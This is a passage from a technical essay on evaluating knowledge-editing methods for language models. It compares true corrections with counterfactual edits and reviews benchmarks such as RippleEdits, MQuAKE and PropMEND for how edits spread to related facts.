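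Most facts don't lie on a ring, so a tester can't count the steps between two answers such as Windhoek and Nairobi. With open models, the tester could instead measure the distance between the internal states for the two answers, though it is not yet known whether this predicts damage as well as the number of steps does.

### A matched comparison

A typical correction and a typical CounterFact edit thus differ in the truth of the new answer, the model's confidence in its old answer, the probability of the new one, the model's familiarity with the fact, and the distance between the two answers. Comparing a CounterFact score with a score on real errors changes all of these at once.

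A tester could separate them with a single model and one set of questions that each have exactly one right answer. The tester would ask each question several times in different wordings, sort the questions by the answers, and then choose targets as in this invented example about capitals:

| Answers before editing | True target | False target |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | No edit needed | Botswana: Gaborone → Francistown |
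| Always the same wrong answer | Namibia: Swakopmund → Windhoek | Namibia: Swakopmund → Walvis Bay |
| A different wrong answer each time | Lesotho: Maseru | Lesotho: Mafeteng |

The false targets need careful matching. Walvis Bay is suitable only if the unedited model assigns it about the same probability as Windhoek, and if the model's internal states for the two cities are about equally far from its state for Swakopmund. Comparing the two Namibia edits then shows the effect of the new answer being true, because the question and the old answer are the same. Comparing the Botswana edit with the false Namibia edit shows whether a right answer is harder to overwrite than a wrong one, provided the model was equally confident in both original answers.

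Perfect matches will be scarce, so the tester should also fit a model to all the edits, such as

log-odds of success = a + b₁T + b₂R + b₃ log p_old + b₄ log p_new + b₅C + b₆d + b₇TC.

T is 1 if the target is true, and R is 1 if the old answer was right. The unedited model gives the old answer probability p_old and the new answer probability p_new, and d is the distance between its internal states for the two answers. C is the logarithm of one plus the number of training passages that mention both the subject and the right answer, so measuring it requires a model with open training data. The last term tests whether familiarity helps true edits and hinders false ones. A positive b₇ would support the explanation that the medical facts suggest.

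The tester should start each edit from a fresh copy of the model and score freely generated answers to both the original and reworded questions, with the unedited model as a control. To measure damage, the tester should count changes to right and wrong answers separately. The test would need about 700 edits of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Hase and colleagues found in 2021. It would probably need fewer if it compared two edits to the same question.

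A smaller version of this comparison may only require reanalyzing an old experiment. Hase and colleagues took a model trained on FEVER and reversed its verdict on each of 10,444 claims, one at a time, recording which other verdicts changed. Some edits did much more damage than others, and the worst 5% each made at least 211 right verdicts wrong. The model had judged about 78% of the claims correctly, so roughly 8,200 of the edits overwrote right answers and 2,300 corrected mistakes, all using the same method. The published results combine the two groups. Separating them would show which kind of edit did more damage when the only possible answers are "true" and "false". The original run took 25 hours on one graphics card.

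## Testing whether an edit reaches related facts

An edit should change some of a model's answers about related facts, so counting the answers it breaks measures only part of its effect. For example, a model that learns that Australia's capital is Canberra, not Sydney, should also revise what it says about the capital's surroundings. Portability questions test whether it does, and the interpretation of the answers depends on whether the edit target is true.

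### The same follow-up question after a true and a false edit

If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a tester might correct it to Canberra, then ask which lake the capital stands on and check the answer, Lake Burley Griffin, in an atlas. But the model may have given that answer before the edit too, because text about the lake often mentions "the Australian capital" without naming the city. If so, a right answer after the edit is no evidence that the edit reached the related fact. HalluEditBench found this pattern with real errors, where unedited models answered some later steps of a chain correctly after missing the first.

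If a second model already answers "Canberra" and an edit changes its answer to Toronto, the edit is almost certainly the cause if the model then puts the capital on Lake Ontario. Whether that answer is right is unclear, as it was when Namibia's capital became Nairobi, because the edit doesn't settle which country Toronto is now in. If Toronto is now in Australia, it may no longer be on Lake Ontario. When an edit instead corrects a real mistake, the related answers are easy to check but hard to attribute to the edit.

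### Many possible worlds

Hase and colleagues call this second difficulty the problem of many possible worlds. Their example is an edit stating that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit doesn't determine which. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis proposed picking the possible world most similar to the actual one, but for many edits nobody can say which world that is. Edits that only deny something have the same problem. For example, an edit stating that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street leaves the new address open.

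Even an edit to an ordinary fact can have more than one possible effect on related facts. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) consider an edit that makes two people siblings. Siblings normally share a father, so one person's father has to change, but which one depends on who adopted whom. Their system can store both updates and let the user choose.

Even when an edit is correct, a test based on real-world facts can require the model to know more than it could infer from the edit. Suppose biologists discover a species and a tester edits a model to classify it, correctly, as a vertebrate. The species either is or isn't venomous, but the edit only makes one answer somewhat more likely, and Hase and colleagues point out that experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

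### A world with exact answers

In response, they build a small world in which they can calculate how an edit should change the model. Like the ring experiments of Nishi and colleagues, this requires training a model from scratch.

1. Take people, places and relations from Wikidata, and decide which properties depend on which. A person's occupation depends on where they studied, for example, and citizenship depends on place of birth.
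2. Generate a corpus of 204 million tokens about this world, containing 100,000 true facts and some deliberate noise.
3. Train a language model with 83 million weights on about five passes through the corpus.
4. Fit a Bayesian model to the same sentences.
5. Edit the language model with LoRA, give the Bayesian model the same new information, and compare their probabilities.

The Bayesian model works by counting. For a person s, the probability of an occupation o is

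P(o | s) = Σₓ P(o | x) P(x | s),

where x runs over places of education. P(x | s) depends on how often the corpus says that s studied at x, and P(o | x) on the occupations of people who studied there. An edit adds observations to the first count. In one version it adds just enough to bring the requested school to a probability of 95%. The formula then gives the new probability of every occupation.

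In one test case, the edit changes where Grace Stone Coates studied to San Salvador University. Her most likely occupation should then change from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model didn't make that change. The same thing happened across the 5,000 test cases:

| Accuracy | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact, all edits | 96% | 100% |
| Dependent fact, all edits | 93% | 76% |
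| Edited fact, where the dependent answer should change | 90% | 100% |
| Dependent fact, where the dependent answer should change | 97% | 1% |

Accuracy on other subjects hardly changed. The right answer changed between the two measurements, so a model that kept its old answers would show almost the same fall from 97% to 1%. The fall therefore doesn't show that the edit damaged the model's knowledge.

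This design specifies what should follow from an edit, but it doesn't show why the model failed to update related facts. A model can memorize each person's occupation separately and never learn that occupations depend on schools. In that case, there is no reason to expect an edit to someone's education to change their occupation. To check this, one could describe a new person's education in the prompt and ask the unedited model for a likely occupation. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, and they tested only one editing method.

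### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues test related facts in ordinary pretrained models. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of question generated from Wikidata. One example edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Kind of question | Example | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
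| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's other sibling? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The first four kinds ask whether the edit has spread and the last two whether it has spread too far.

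The benchmark has three subsets. The recent one has 2,000 facts that entered or changed in Wikidata after July 2022, which were true and too new for the models tested. The random one has 1,000 false edits, with targets drawn from other facts with the same relation. The popular one has 1,000 false edits of the same kind about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. This puts true and false edits in one benchmark under one scoring rule. For ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the scores were:

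| Accuracy (%) | Recent, true | Random, false | Popular, false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 16.7 | 54.3 | 22.0 |
| Compositionality I | 47.8 | 35.5 | 37.4 |
| Compositionality II | 50.0 | 49.5 | 16.2 |
| Subject aliasing | 93.6 | 96.0 | 100 |
| Preservation | 97.6 | 17.8 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 59.3 | 38.9 | 20.6 |
| Average | 60.8 | 48.7 | 49.4 |

The recent subset's lead over the random one comes entirely from the preservation row, so its higher average doesn't show that true edits spread better. Without that row, the random edits would be slightly ahead, at 54.8% to 53.5%. On logical generalization, the true edits did worst of all.

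The subsets also differ in ways other than whether their edits are true. Recent edits are meant to add a fact the model lacks, whereas the others are meant to replace one it has. The subsets also cover different relations, and their subjects average about 7,400 page views a day in the popular subset, 190 in the recent one and 68 in the random one. Even the popular and random subsets, which both contain false edits, are 32 points apart on logical generalization. Cohen and colleagues suggest this may be because more facts depend on an edit to a famous subject. When they put the edit in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights, LLaMA averaged between 81% and 83% on all three subsets. Much of the variation in the table may therefore occur only when an edit changes the weights.

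They also looked at 200 of the questions that LLaMA failed after ROME edits. LLaMA gave the old answer to only 20.5% of them. It avoided answering 45%, with text such as "unknown", and wrote something wrong or irrelevant for the rest. The edit therefore had some effect in most of these failures, but a plain accuracy score doesn't distinguish them from failures where it had none.

#### Which questions count

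RippleEdits scores only edits that worked, and only questions for which the unedited model knows the other facts required. If an edit changes someone's mother, for example, the testers check that the model can name the new mother's children before asking about the person's siblings. These checks are sensible, but they leave each model with a different set of questions. For LLaMA, 44% of the recent questions and 87% of the popular ones remained. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that between 18 and 99 of its 100 edits remained, depending on the model and method, and warns against comparing the scores directly.

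The filter doesn't remove questions that the model already answers as the edit requires. This can affect scores substantially: Pohl and colleagues found that an unedited GPT-J outscored all four edited versions on RippleEdits.

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, drop the filter, so that every method faces the same questions, and include the unedited model. They also noticed that many answers appear word for word in the edit itself. This was true of 46% of the questions whose answers the edit should affect, and a model can pass those by copying. Their results for a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights separate the two groups:

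| Accuracy (%) | Answer stated in the edit | Answer not stated in the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| Further training on the edit, all weights | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| Edit placed in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |

Further training scored very well in the first column but worse than no editing in the second. PropMEND is a version of MEND that is trained on follow-up questions instead of rewordings. Even so, its gain from 9.2% to 22.4% shows only that it fixed at least about 15% of the questions the unedited model got wrong.

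Many of the other failures may come from gaps in the model's knowledge rather than from the editing method. A model that never learned who Keir Starmer's siblings are can't name the prime minister's siblings, even if an edit teaches it that he is prime minister. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second test around invented people and well-known real entities, such as countries. One text states that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and a follow-up question asks for the currency of the country where he was born. The model can't have read about Jacobson before, and the answer isn't in dispute, so the test avoids both sides of the trade-off. PropMEND scored 64.0% when its training had covered the real entities and the relations in the questions, and 17.7% when both were new to it. However, the test only adds facts, because the model has no wrong answers about an invented person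 to correct.

Dong and colleagues keep the real subjects. To handle missing knowledge, they instead drop questions whose intermediate facts the model lacks, rewrite the answers to fit the model's existing beliefs, or state the missing fact in the question. Their editing method infers what should follow from an edit and edits that too. With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this raised logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%, while success on the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. The method may be useful in practice, but the higher score partly reflects the extra edits, so it shouldn't count as evidence that a single edit spreads to related facts.

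### Questions with several steps

MQuAKE (Zhong et al., 2023) tests edits with questions that chain facts together. It includes counterfactual edits and a subset based on real changes over time. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen et al., 2026) illustrates the format with an edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building. The edited model should then answer "France" when asked which country the tallest building is in.

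They used ROME to edit GPT-J at an early layer, then asked about each step separately and about both together. When the edit concerned the first step, the model got 92.5% of the first steps and 90.8% of the second steps right, but only 28.3% of the combined questions. Lack of knowledge can't explain most of that gap. When the edit concerned the second step, accuracy on the combined questions was 3.9%. One explanation is that the model works out the intermediate answer in its early layers and looks up the next fact in later ones, past the layer holding the edit. Writing the same edit into six layers raised average accuracy on combined questions from 16.1% to 31.6%, but the score on CounterFact's neighbors fell from 76.3% to 17.0%.

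The model had to answer these questions without writing out intermediate steps, so the results may not apply to models that reason first. Papers also score MQuAKE differently. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) counts a question as passed if the new answer is more probable than the old one, the same lenient rule CounterFact uses.

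*Propagation and Pitfalls* (Hua, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReCoE, which tests more directly whether an edit caused the new answer. Its 5,037 questions require comparing, sorting, counting or similar reasoning. One asks whether the Chicago Blackhawks or the Pittsburgh Penguins have won more Stanley Cups, and the edits change the records so that the answer becomes the Penguins. The main score is the share of originally correct answers that change to the new answer, which excludes answers the model would have given without the edit.

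When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning, 31.3% of its answers flipped with the new facts in the prompt, 14.0% after fine-tuning and 2.8% after MEMIT. After fine-tuning, the model could mostly still reason from the facts it recalled, but it often failed to recall the edited ones. After MEMIT, only 15% of the written reasoning supported the final answer, down from 87%.

A flipped answer can still result from damage to the model. When the 13-billion-parameter model had to answer directly, MEMIT flipped the answers to 41.5% of the comparison questions but only 0.4% of those asking for the largest or latest of something. Many comparisons offer only two options, so a damaged model that guesses would often give the new answer by chance.

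### Negated and true-or-false questions

A model that has absorbed a fact should at least distinguish it from its negation. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tests this with nine locate-then-edit methods, each making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. One edit makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The researchers then give the model two prompts, one ending in "is" and the other in "is not". They also reverse the procedure and edit the model with the negated sentence. In a separate test, they present the edited fact as a statement and ask whether it is true. For MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, the shares of prompts completed with the edit target, and the accuracy on statements, were:

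| Edit set | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" | True-or-false accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% | 64.6% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 64.4% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% | 60.9% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 32.8% |

In the second and third columns of results, the target is the wrong answer, so lower figures are better. The paper concludes that all nine methods collapse on all four sets. That conclusion is too strong for Wiki-Counterfact, where no method gave the target after "is not" more than 8.2% of the time on Llama, or 14.8% on Qwen 2.5 7B, the other model tested.

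The other results are less surprising given how these methods work. They write the new fact at the last token of the subject, which the model reads before it reaches "not" in the Darrieux prompt. The edit acts on the same internal state with or without "not", and later layers must process the negation. Unedited models may also do this badly. If Llama completed "is not" with "French" before the edit and "English" after it, the edit would have faithfully replaced one fact with another in a model that already handled negation badly. The published tables don't include the unedited model, so they can't rule this out. They also don't separate the effect of one edit from the accumulated damage of 2,000 edits.

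The true-or-false scores are closer to having a baseline because they leave out statements that the model called true both before and after editing. On Qwen 2.5 7B, MEMIT scored 37.3% on CounterFact and 13.6% on Wiki-Counterfact. But the right answer is always "true", so a model can score well by agreeing with everything. This may explain why another method, EMMET, produced the target for only 38.2% of MQuAKE prompts on Qwen but scored 74.1% on the statements.

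#### Whether this applies to real errors

The zsRE results come closest to an answer, if the targets in this version are true, as they were in the version Meng and colleagues used. The negation problem was worse on zsRE than on CounterFact. However, nobody removed the questions the model already answered correctly, so some of the 87.0% may predate the edits.

The negation failure probably carries over, because the position of the edit doesn't depend on whether its target is true. The true-or-false result is less certain to carry over, since a model's other knowledge may support a true statement and contradict a false one. HalluEditBench offers some direct evidence, since on its verified errors only the method that put the fact in the prompt clearly improved answers to yes-or-no questions. A proper test would repeat the negation experiment on such errors and include the unedited model.

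### Follow-up questions from logical rules

Writing follow-up questions by hand limits how many topics a benchmark can cover. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*. They collect facts about the edited subjects from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, and use a program called AMIE3 to extract rules from patterns in these facts. A language model then turns the rules and facts into questions with answers.

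One of their example rules is that married people share a nationality. Under this rule, if an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, her husband should become Australian too. But the rule only describes a tendency, so a model could reasonably keep him British. The answer key therefore has the many-possible-worlds problem, because it accepts only one of the reasonable answers.

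The results, measured by word overlap with the expected answer on one of two datasets, are odd:

| Method and model | Edited facts | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 medium | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| Constrained fine-tuning, GPT-2 large | 24.6 | 0.5 |
| Knowledge Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 1.3 | 14.3 |

Moteu Ngoli and colleagues take the last row as a sign that Knowledge Neurons, which changes individual neurons associated with a fact, is good at spreading edits. A simpler reading is that the edits mostly failed and the model answered from what it already knew. Some questions can be answered correctly this way. For example, one item is about where Carl Sagan worked, and its follow-up asks for his occupation. The expected answer, "author", wouldn't change if he had worked somewhere else. Without a score for the unedited model, there is no way to tell whether an edit produced any of these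 answers. The first two rows are also weak evidence about spreading, because scores on the edited facts are low and a failed edit can't spread to related facts.

### Scoring failed and passed questions separately

The remedy for the attribution problem is to ask every follow-up question before the edit and split the questions by the result. Let p be the share that the unedited model passes. After the edit, let f be the share of failed questions that the model now gets right, and b the share of passed questions that it now gets wrong. The usual score combines all three:

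score = (1 − p)f + p(1 − b)

The unedited GPT-J scores p = 54.3% on RippleEdits. Suppose an edited model scores 50%. The edit may have fixed none of the questions GPT-J failed and broken 8% of those it passed (f = 0%, b = 8%), or it may have fixed 30% and broken 33% (f = 30%, b = 33%). In the second case the edit carries over to related facts but does a lot of damage, while in the first it does little of either. The score is the same in both cases, so f and b are needed to tell them apart.

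For a true correction, f is the evidence that the edit spread, provided the tester takes a few precautions. The model should already know the fact that connects the edit to the question, such as which lake Canberra stands on. The tester should group questions whose answers appear in the edit separately. The model will also answer some previously failed questions correctly by chance or through practice with the format, so the tester should make an unrelated edit of the same kind and subtract its f.

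The same split works for counterfactual edits if "pass" means giving the answer that the edit implies. The advantage of a false target is that the model will pass few questions before the edit. But the tester should keep only questions that have the same answer in every plausible version of the edited world. After the Toronto edit, the tester can fairly ask for the capital of the Commonwealth of Australia, but not which continent that capital is on.

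Testing stronger models will take more questions. The small Llama model in the PropMEND experiment failed about 1,440 of the 1,586 questions whose answers weren't stated in the edit, which is plenty for measuring f. A model that already passed 95% of them would fail only about 80.
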